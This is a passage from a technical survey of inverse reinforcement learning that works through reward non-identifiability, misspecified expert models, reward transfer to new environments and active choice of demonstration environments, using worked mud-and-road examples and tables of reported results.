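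A sensible account of a person's goals and mistakes is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that complexity depends on the programming language. A contrived language could give the sensible account the shortest program.

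A simpler argument, which doesn't rely on that step, is that an expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. In the mud example, suppose mud is worth +4.386, each road cell is worth +1, and the expert prefers lower totals, with the same amount of randomness as before. The model still predicts mud on 20% of trips with the three-cell detour and 64.9% with the five-cell detour. Adding maps can't reveal the swapped signs, although a second map would distinguish an exact planner from a two-step one. The negated explanation is also about as simple as the original, yet a robot that maximised the negated reward would choose the worse route on both maps.

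The learner also cannot guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. Behaviour alone cannot supply these. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they presumably share some such assumptions. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the assumptions have to be, so a learner may be able to assume a little and infer the rest.

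### Learning how the expert plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested such a learner. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. A model in which people make only random errors can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

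Shah and colleagues proposed three assumptions:

- **Assumption 1:** The expert plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- **Assumption 2a:** The expert is close to optimal.
- **Assumption 2b:** The learner knows the expert's reward in some tasks.

Assumption 1 lets the learner combine evidence from many tasks, but it doesn't rule out the negated reward. Either of the other two assumptions can, so each algorithm uses one of them alongside Assumption 1.

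Both algorithms use a VIN with ten rounds of value iteration. The VIN takes a map and a reward and returns the probability of each action in every cell. The error is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the expert's policy, so it is low when the VIN gives high probability to the expert's actions. Gradient descent can reduce the error by changing the VIN's weights, the rewards, or both.

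Algorithm 1 uses the known rewards of Assumption 2b:

1. Train the VIN on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to turn a reward into the expert's policy.
2. Freeze the VIN. For each of 1,000 other tasks, adjust the reward until the VIN reproduces the expert's policy.

Algorithm 2 uses Assumption 2a and has no known rewards from the expert:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on 7,000 random tasks, and train the VIN to imitate it.
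2. Freeze the VIN, and infer a first estimate of the reward for each of the expert's 8,000 policies.
3. Starting from these estimates, train the VIN and the rewards together.

The final step includes only a small penalty on large network weights, so the starting point is what keeps the planner close to optimal.

The tasks were random gridworlds of 14 by 14 cells, seven of which had non-zero rewards. An agent could move in four directions or stay put, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of expert by altering value iteration:

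- An **optimal** expert makes no errors.
- A **naive** expert overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't expect to do so later. It may set out for a large reward and stop at a smaller one on the way.
- A **sophisticated** expert has the same weakness but anticipates it, and may take a longer or riskier route to avoid the temptation.
- A **myopic** expert plans only a few steps ahead and can miss a large reward further away.
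- An **overconfident** expert thinks the most likely outcome of a move is even more likely than it is, so it takes risks.
- An **underconfident** expert makes the opposite error and takes unnecessary detours.

Each also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, for twelve experts in total. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured the true reward this earned as a percentage of the maximum.

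### Does an exact planner do better than a learned one?

For the optimal expert, Shah and colleagues replaced the VIN with exact soft value iteration and backpropagated through that. The inferred rewards achieved 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. They concluded that learning the expert's biases helps somewhat, but that using an approximate planner hurts much more.

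The main text and appendix are inconsistent about the figure for Algorithm 2. The main text defines Algorithm 2 as training the planner and rewards jointly, but the appendix lists 86.2% under a variant that alternates between training the two, and 88.5% under joint training. The appendix labels are probably right, because they match the text's statement that joint training does better. If so, the correct figure for Algorithm 2 is 88.5%, still well below 98.1%.

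A more serious limitation is that the comparison uses only the optimal expert, whose behaviour the exact planner models correctly. The appendix gives results for all twelve. Averaging them separately for experts with and without noise gives a different picture:

| Method | Six experts without noise | Six noisy experts | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN trained to imitate an optimal expert | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
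| VIN trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational expert | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2, joint training | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Joint training without the optimal starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Across all twelve experts, Algorithm 1 earned 89.5% and exact planning earned 71.9%. Exact planning did better for all six experts without noise, even though five of them were biased. It did worse for five of the six noisy experts, and earned only 8.7% when the expert was optimal apart from its noise.

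The planner's exactness is unlikely to have caused those losses. For every noisy expert, the exact planner scored within six percentage points of the VIN trained on optimal behaviour, and both seem to have treated random moves as deliberate. The experiment shows that a wrong assumption about noise can lower the score much more than an approximate planner does. Exact planning led Algorithm 1 by about 9 points without noise and trailed it by about 44 with noise. An exact planner with the right noise level might have beaten both, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show that a learned planner is better than an exact one.

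It is also unclear from the table how much Algorithm 1 gained from learning systematic biases. When the experts were not noisy, it did no better on average than a VIN that assumed the expert was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that an expert who eventually reaches the best location reveals where it is, even if the route is poor. The clearest gains were for the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated experts, where Algorithm 1 earned 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the VIN trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

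The last row of the table resembles the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the rewards earned almost nothing. But this method predicted actions best on new maps, where the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. For the optimal expert, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 62.0% for Algorithm 1 and 25.7% for exact planning. The planner and reward worked well together, but the reward was useless with any other planner. Exact planning produced the best reward for this expert but the worst predictions. Many cells have several equally good actions, which lowers every method's accuracy but doesn't explain such a large difference between them.

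### Predicting the reward directly

Algorithm 1 learns a planner and then searches for a reward that makes the planner reproduce the expert's behaviour. With a set of known rewards, the learner can skip both steps and train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reran Shah and colleagues' benchmark with a network that takes the expert's policy and outputs a reward for every cell. The network matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve experts and came close to the maximum score for each. It used 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for validation, the same total number of known rewards as before.

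Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the learned planner was the bottleneck. Algorithm 1 can make errors when it models the expert and again when it searches for a reward through that model. Their results support this explanation but don't separate the two sources of error, and the new network also had a different architecture.

With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predicted reward provably approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how probable each one is. This doesn't require the expert to be rational. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, the demonstrations were gestures towards the goal that never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while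 three standard imitation methods made no progress.

The method needs many tasks with known rewards, and the new behaviour must come from the same kind of expert as the training data. On a version of the robot task with misleading demonstrations, average progress was 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 reward labels for each, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labels for each. When the labels didn't cover the situations that a policy might explore, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy exploited these errors. The known reward for each training task serves the same purpose as Assumption 2b, so this approach also relies on information that isn't in the demonstrations.

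### How much error in the expert model is acceptable?

Most IRL methods assume a simple model of how the expert plans, rather than learning one, and rely on it being close enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far an expert can depart from the three most common models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising) before the learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. In Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of one of these results, assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert gives the right optimal policies only if the real expert takes optimal actions more often than any others.

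A short-sighted expert can violate this condition. Suppose the true costs are 1 for a road cell and 3.386 for mud, and the expert looks two steps ahead. Every detour of two or more cells appears to the expert to cost 2. The expert therefore crosses the mud on 20% of trips whether the detour has three cells or five, even though crossing is the better choice when the detour has five.

A learner that assumes exact planning now has two maps, which would normally be enough to determine both costs. It solves $m - 3c = 1.386$ and $m - 5c = 1.386$, whose only solution is $c = 0$ and $m = 1.386$. These costs fit both maps perfectly, but they are wrong because the planning was not exact. With a road cost of zero, a robot would drive any distance to avoid one mud cell.

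Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification of the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a similar result by Hong and others for continuous actions, where arbitrarily small errors in the expert model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters.

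The discount factor is one example. Suppose the detour has 100 road cells and experts discount by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the detour's discounted cost is 63.4. If 20% of experts take an immediate mud crossing instead, the mud must cost 64.8. A learner that assumes no discounting uses the full 100 and infers a mud cost of 101.4, about 57% too high.

Without restrictions on the form of the reward, the error has no limit. Any potential $\Phi$ can shape a reward without changing the behaviour that the learner predicts, but only if the shaping uses the learner's own discount factor, $\gamma'$. If the expert's discount factor is $\gamma$, the added term splits into two parts:

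$$\gamma'\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma' - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed term is harmless if the planner uses the correct discount factor. The other term is a real bonus for entering certain states. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\gamma' = 0.96$, each visit to a state with a potential of 1,000 earns a bonus of 10. The demonstrations cannot rule out this bonus, because all these rewards fit them equally well. Skalse and Abate show more generally that models whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping cannot tolerate any error in the discount factor.

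This worst-case result shows that a bad reward is among those that fit, but not that a particular algorithm will choose it. In the example with the 100-cell detour, a fixed road cost rules out arbitrary potentials, so the error is large but limited. Skalse and Abate also describe experiments by Chan and others in which misspecified models led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. So improving the expert model is still worthwhile, even though the theory gives no general guarantee for a model that is nearly right.

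Some errors are much less serious. Villin and colleagues show that if the learner is wrong only about how random the expert is, it recovers the true reward multiplied by a constant. For instance, suppose an expert with $\beta = 2$ has a road cost of 1 and a mud cost of 4.386. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ and sees enough maps infers costs of 2 and 8.77. The ratio is the same, so the best route is the same on every map. (If the learner fixes the road cost at 1 in advance, it can't rescale both costs, and a wrong $\beta$ distorts the mud cost.)

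Villin and colleagues also allow the expert to be slightly mistaken about the task. As long as a single reward near the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the only extra loss is the expert's own suboptimality. The two-step expert doesn't meet this condition. Costs of 0 and 1.386 explain its behaviour on both maps, but they are not close to the true costs.

Economists have a similar problem with human choices. Rawat and Rust describe structural estimation as an attempt to infer people's reward, discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics from their behaviour. If drivers avoid mud because they mistakenly believe cars usually get stuck in it, fitting a model with the real probabilities will make the avoidance look like a dislike of mud.

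### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, rather than a detailed model of the expert's mistakes. For each demonstrator, the learner keeps every reward function under which the shortfall is within the limit. It then intersects these sets, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of candidates but not enlarge it.

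Suppose a demonstrator crosses the mud on 20% of trips and otherwise takes the three-cell detour. If $m$ is above 3, the detour is better and the average loss is $0.2(m-3)$. If $m$ is below 3, the mud is better and the average loss is $0.8(3-m)$. If the average loss is known to be at most 0.4, $m$ must be between 2.5 and 5. Suppose a second demonstrator always crosses the mud and is known to lose at most 1.5 per trip. Then $m$ can be at most 4.5, which narrows the range to between 2.5 and 4.5. If the true cost is 4.386, the second demonstrator always takes the worse route, but its demonstrations still help estimate $m$ because its loss has a known limit.

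Kim and colleagues write these conditions as linear constraints with the values as extra unknowns, so the learner doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for each reward it considers. The constraints may still allow uninformative rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. From the rewards that satisfy the constraints, the learner selects the one that gives the demonstrators the greatest advantage over a poor baseline, such as a random policy.

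They prove that the set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires demonstrators varied enough that at least one demonstrator's limit rules out each badly wrong reward. They also construct cases where maximum entropy IRL retains a fixed error while their own method's error bound becomes arbitrarily small. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to common behaviour, even when that behaviour is wrong because most demonstrators share the same gap in their knowledge.

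The test used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and took the normal route past the others. The shortfall is how far the truly optimal policy fell below the best score under the learned reward, so zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. When each successive demonstrator knew more portals, and the last knew all of them, the shortfall dropped to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL.

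A second experiment trained a small language model to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model preferred a correct sequence to one with at most one error. With all five demonstrators, it did so 75% of the time. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the rates were 70% for the new method and 32% for maximum entropy IRL, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

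The demonstrators in both experiments made consistent errors from ignorance, which is a difficult case for a method that assumes mistakes are random. The new method also depends on how the limits are set. In the mud example, the first demonstrator's true loss is 0.277 if mud costs 4.386. Setting the limit at 0.1 would restrict $m$ to between 2.875 and 3.5 and exclude the true value. A very loose limit would exclude almost nothing, and the guarantee for demonstrators who are far from optimal requires limits close to their actual losses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these losses may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance.

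People can also demonstrate a task badly because they aren't paying attention to everything they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single rationality number $\beta$ with a separate number for each feature of the reward. The learner starts with unguided demonstrations, then asks for more and directs the person's attention to features the first set left unclear. It fits one reward to both sets but allows the person's attention to differ between them.

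Suppose attention multiplies a feature's weight in a person's choices. Someone whose weight on noise is 2 but who gives it a quarter of their full attention will then act like a fully attentive person whose weight is 0.5. More unguided demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations, but a demonstration given after a reminder about noise can, provided the reminder changes the person's attention and not their preference.

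## When does a learned reward still work in a new environment?

Whether a learned reward transfers depends on what has changed. In the mud example, the layout changes if the detour grows from three road cells to five. The dynamics change if better tyres make a car less likely to get stuck. The discount factor changes if the new planner gives the distant future more weight than the expert did. The features change if the new map has ice, which no expert crossed.

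A new layout is the easiest case, because the learner already has a reward for every kind of cell and only needs those rewards to be right. Ice is the hardest case, because the demonstrations contain no information about it, but a neural-network reward will still output a number for it.

To measure how well a reward transfers, Villin and colleagues use the suboptimality of the learned reward $r$ in an environment $P$:

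$$\text{SubOpt}(r,P) = V_P^{*}(r^E) - V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r^E)$$

The first term is the best value an agent could achieve under the expert's true reward $r^E$. The second is the value under $r^E$ of the policy that is best for $r$. Both include the entropy bonus from soft value iteration. The worst-case suboptimality is the largest loss over a set of environments.

Suppose the true costs are 1 for a road cell and 4.386 for mud. A learner that has seen only the three-cell map might learn costs of 0.5 and 2.886, which fit equally well. It loses nothing on the original map, 0.12 on the five-cell map, and 0.36 on a map with an eight-cell detour, which is the largest loss for any detour of one to ten cells.

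### Why a perfect fit guarantees so little

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward's perfect fit in one environment guarantees nothing about an environment with different dynamics. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (the rankings are opposite). Whatever the expert does, two rewards that both fit its behaviour perfectly can be at distance 1 once the dynamics change, even if the change is tiny and affects only one state.

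The reason is that the learner can move reward between the outcomes of an action, as in the earlier example where a car gets stuck in the mud half the time. An average penalty of 5 could come from a penalty of $5+k$ for getting stuck and $5-k$ for getting through, and every value of $k$ fits the original demonstrations perfectly. If the chance of getting stuck falls to 49%, the average penalty becomes $5 - 0.02k$. Crossing the mud then earns an average reward of 15 if $k = 1{,}000$, but carries an average penalty of 25 if $k = -1{,}000$.

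The result for discount factors is similar. As the previous section showed, shaping with one discount factor leaves a bonus for entering certain states when the planner uses another, and this bonus can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the two discount factors are, the rewards that fit can rank policies in opposite ways. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state, so there is no choice between a small reward now and a larger one later.

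These proofs assume that rewards can be arbitrarily large. If every outcome in the mud example must have a reward between −10 and 10, $k$ must be between −5 and 5, and the average penalty stays between 4.9 and 5.1. A learned reward can therefore transfer to a slightly different environment if there is a justified limit on its size. Larger changes require demonstrations from more than one environment or a restriction on the form of the reward.

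### How different must the demonstration environments be?

The rank condition tests whether two environments together determine the reward up to a constant, but it assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use their two-state example to show how badly a reward learned from a nearly perfect fit can transfer.

The rank condition holds in that example, but a reward with the opposite sign to the true one fits both experts almost perfectly. The true reward is 1 for each step in the second state and 0 for each step in the first, and the discount factor is 0.9.

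In a third environment, an agent in the second state can choose whether to stay there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that planning with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in this environment, where nobody could collect more than 10 in discounted reward. (Solving the example with the settings printed in the paper gives a smaller loss, about 1.1, but the reversed reward still makes the agent leave the better state too often.)

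They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. Each subspace here is the set of shaping changes in one environment. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, $\theta_2$, measures how close the subspaces come to sharing another direction. The rank condition holds exactly when $\theta_2 > 0$.

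To see why the size of the angle matters, imagine that each environment confines the reward to a narrow strip. Its width depends on how well the learner has fitted that environment's expert. Two strips that cross at right angles leave only a small region where the reward can be, but two nearly parallel strips overlap along a great length. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, its suboptimality in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor is at most

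$$\varepsilon = \frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $C$ depends on the problem. An angle of 10 degrees makes this bound 66 times as large as an angle of 90 degrees. In their analysis, the number of demonstrations needed from each expert grows with $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$. Making up for the smaller angle would therefore take about 4,300 times as many.

The bound is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting an actual loss. For a soft-optimal expert, $C$ contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With rewards of at most 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge the constants are large and may be improvable. In their simulations, two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the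 learned reward transferred better to a grid with a third wind direction and to one with no wind and rearranged controls.

They also prove a bound for a single expert. The loss in a new environment is small if the fit is good, the possible rewards are bounded, and the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who allow rewards to be any size and to depend on outcomes. It therefore helps to have demonstrations from environments that differ from one another, but if there is only one, the new environment should resemble it.

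### Rewards that depend only on the state

When only one environment is available, making the reward depend only on the state can remove the ambiguity. Fu, Luo and Levine built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in 2018. They wanted a "disentangled" reward, which gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set.

AIRL's discriminator estimates the probability that a step from state $s$ to $s'$ came from the expert, using the learner's current policy $\pi$:

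$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ is a shaping term that is discarded after training. If training succeeds, the learner's policy matches the expert's and $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f = \log \pi$. For a soft-optimal expert in a deterministic environment, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals the true reward plus $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the value function for that reward. One solution is therefore for $g$ to equal the true reward and $h$ to equal $V$.

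Without the state-only restriction, $g$ could depend on the action and equal $\log \pi$, with $h = 0$. Such a reward favours pressing "right" wherever the expert pressed it, even if the controls are later reversed. If the reward depends only on the state, it favours the place that pressing "right" used to reach, so a planner can find a new way there.

A learned reward still works in a new environment only if the true reward does not depend on actions and the dynamics let the learner separate a function of the current state from a function of the next one. Fu, Luo and Levine call this second condition decomposability. The chessboard described earlier is not decomposable.

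Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a different condition for discount factors close to 1. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the state transition matrix under the expert's policy and $I$ the identity matrix. They argue that a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank $|S| - 1$.

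To estimate how often the condition holds when $\mathbf{P}$ is unknown, Zhang and colleagues treat $\mathbf{P}$ as random. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which favours no particular set of probabilities. They then use random matrix theory to study the singular values, which show how close a matrix is to losing rank. As the number of states grows, one singular value is exactly zero and the rest approach 1, so the condition holds with high probability. This is still true with a limited number of obstacles. They conclude that AIRL's transfer failures come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it, not from its design.

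The rank condition is not enough to identify the reward. In one of the environments in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, actions have no effect, yet the matrix has the required rank of 1. The reversed reward, which also depends only on the state, fits the expert perfectly there. Because the matrix averages over the expert's actions, it doesn't measure whether different actions lead to different places, which is what makes choices informative. That must still be checked separately. Random transitions drawn separately for each action would probably identify the reward, but because the actions then have different effects, not because the rank condition holds. Such transitions are also unlike those in a maze, where each step reaches only a few neighbouring cells.

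### Choosing where to watch the expert

If a state-only reward isn't plausible, the learner can collect demonstrations in several environments. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose these environments from a fixed set. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but the expert has little time, for example in a laboratory that can vary the weight or friction of the objects a person handles.

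Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. In each round, the learner picks an environment, observes one or more demonstrations there and updates the weights. The update ignores directions in weight space that cannot be identified from that environment, so that sampling noise doesn't move the estimate along them.

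The choice of environment depends on the curvature of the soft value, described earlier. Let $H_P$ be the matrix of second derivatives for environment $P$, and let $H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the first $k$ rounds. Once the learner has some information in every identifiable direction $v$, the information gain of an environment is

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H_k\, v}$$

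It is high if the environment reveals a lot about some direction that the earlier demonstrations revealed little about. Suppose the learner in the mud example has seen one trip on the three-cell map and one on the four-cell map. With the true costs, the gains are:

| Detour on the map | Gain after these two trips | Gain after a third trip, on the seven-cell map |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 1.0 | 0.59 |
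| 4 cells | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 5 cells | 5.2 | 0.76 |
| 7 cells | 7.8 | 0.89 |
| 10 cells | 1.6 | 0.18 |

The seven-cell map is the best choice for the third trip. The ten-cell map still provides little information because so few experts take the detour. The third trip also lowers the gain of every other map, because all the maps provide information about the same two costs.

When the estimate is already fairly close, the loss from transferring the reward to an environment is roughly proportional to the squared error in the weights, scaled by that environment's curvature. Villin and colleagues show that this loss is at most the gain $g_k(P)$ times a factor that barely changes from round to round. The environment with the highest gain is therefore where the current reward might perform worst, and it is also the most useful one to observe next.

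The difficulty is that the gains depend on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. If it started by assuming that all costs were zero, it would expect an even split between the routes on every map. After the first two trips, it would then choose the ten-cell map, with an estimated gain of 85 instead of the true 1.6. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. Visit the environments in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to predict how the expert would behave in each.
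2. In each later round, calculate the gains from the current estimate and choose the environment with the highest one.

If the expert can't wait between rounds, the learner can also choose all the environments in advance using the zero reward, but it then risks mistakes like the one above.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in any environment $P$, including one outside the set, is at most of the order

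$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that the available environments can identify together. The effective dimension, $d_\star$, is larger when random outcomes make the demonstrations noisier. This bound requires the first phase to take no more than half the rounds, and $m$ must not be too large.

The first term roughly halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. It doesn't depend on how many environments are available, although that number affects the length of the first phase. If the learner kept taking the environments in turn, the number of environments would replace $d_U$ in Villin and colleagues' bound. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee when there are many environments and few unknown directions.

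The second term is a bias that more demonstrations cannot reduce. $B$ is the maximum size of the weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments identify. For environments in the original set, $g_\perp(P)$ is zero. For example, if no training map has ice, any map where ice affects the best route may have this bias. Another example is the loss of 0.12 on the five-cell map by a learner that had seen only the three-cell map. Removing the bias requires adding an environment that reveals the missing part of the reward.

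### Does active selection help in practice?

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and the test used 1,000 environments outside the set. In a uniformly diverse set, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst-case suboptimality in hundredths, averaged over 20 runs:

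| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase algorithm | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
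| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When each was trained on one environment, IRL did worse than behavioural cloning on both sets. Learning a reward therefore does not by itself make a policy robust to new dynamics. A planner can exploit parts of the reward that the demonstrations did not determine, whereas a cloned policy repeats actions that made sense in the original environment.

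On the uniformly diverse set, most of the improvement came from using several environments. Using them in turn reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Active selection unsurprisingly reduced it only a little more, because it chose the environments about equally often. On the arbitrarily diverse set, using the environments in turn did only slightly better than cloning, and active selection had a loss about a third lower than using them in turn. It most often chose environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, along with one that was very different from the rest.

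The theory doesn't fully explain these results. There were only ten environments and probably more than ten identifiable directions, so the bound gives active selection no advantage over choosing the environments in turn. The best method also skipped the first phase, even though the proof requires that phase.

The same happened in a test with 100 random mazes. Without the first phase, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that taking turns reached with 100. The two-phase algorithm caught up after about 60. The first phase lasted a third of the 100 rounds, so it didn't visit every maze. This test measured the loss on the mazes available for training, so it shows that active selection needs fewer demonstrations, but not that the reward works in new mazes.

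All these experiments used small problems with exact planning and experts that behaved exactly as the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural networks by calculating the curvature for only the last layer, but they leave this for future work.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

Sometimes the learner can't collect more demonstrations and has to act with several rewards still possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides the options into three groups. Most IRL methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, with no guarantee that it is close to the true one. Robust methods choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. Averaging methods choose the one with the smallest average loss over those rewards.

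The last two both depend on which rewards the learner considers possible. After seeing only the three-cell map, it knows that mud costs $3c + 1.386$, where $c$ is the cost of a road cell. Suppose it now has to pick one route on the five-cell map:

| Possible values of $c$ | Worst loss from mud | Worst loss from detour | Robust choice | Choice by average, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
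| 0 to 1 | 1.386 | 0.614 | Detour | Detour |
| 0 to 2 | 1.386 | 2.614 | Mud | Mud |

The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either range. Lazzati and Metelli make a similar criticism of robust methods, which need some limit on the rewards because the worst-case loss would otherwise be infinite. They add that robust policies can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute.

Averaging is easier because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. But the average still depends on the weight given to each reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They limit the state values and the differences in value between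 actions instead, which gives every relevant policy the same weight in the original environment, but may not do so in the new one.

Their centroids have simple formulas. For an optimal expert, the centroid is a reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state it visited and 0 for any other action there. For a soft-optimal expert that visits every state, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The learner can estimate these centroids from demonstrations without knowing the dynamics, then plan with them under new constraints, such as areas it must not enter.

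The drawback is that the centroid contains little beyond the expert's policy. In the mud example, it gives mud a reward of $\ln 0.2$ and the whole detour a reward of $\ln 0.8$, however long the detour is. On the five-cell map, it predicts mud with probability 0.2, just as a behavioural clone does, and loses 0.42, while the arbitrary guess of $c = 0.5$ loses only 0.12. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow controls on a grid, and their method favoured repeating the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. Repeating them may be reasonable if the actions themselves matter, but it is a poor choice if the expert cared about where they led.

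### Reducing the error after choosing a reward

Another option is to select one reward by assumption and then estimate it as accurately as possible. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, with the same kind of normalisation as GenPQR. It uses expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary records of states and actions, without rewards, from a target environment.

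Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations together, as a single minimax problem. One set of functions represents the unknown values, and another is used to find where the equations fail. The more obvious approach is to estimate the reward in the source and then plan with it in the target. However, the source estimate never satisfies its equations exactly, so the planning step includes the leftover error as part of the reward.

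Near the solution, the joint method has the same effect as correcting the target equation for the source error. In a simplified case with one unknown, suppose the source equation is $q = 1 + 0.9q$, which has the solution 10. If the solver stops at 9.5, the right-hand side is 9.55, so the equation is off by 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by $1 - 0.9$ gives 0.5, the amount missing from the estimate. Planning in two separate steps would use 9.5, but the joint method accounts for the missing 0.5. It cannot correct errors in the estimated source dynamics, because the correction is computed from those dynamics. It also needs source data that cover the states and actions important in the target.

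Hao and colleagues tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. The source and target differed in their dynamics, discount factor and temperature. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target temperature of 0.05, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy improved much less, with its regret (loss compared with the best policy) falling from 0.171 to 0.168. At two higher temperatures, regret fell by about 4% and 1%. The joint method therefore seems most useful when the values themselves are needed, for example to predict how well a treatment policy will do.

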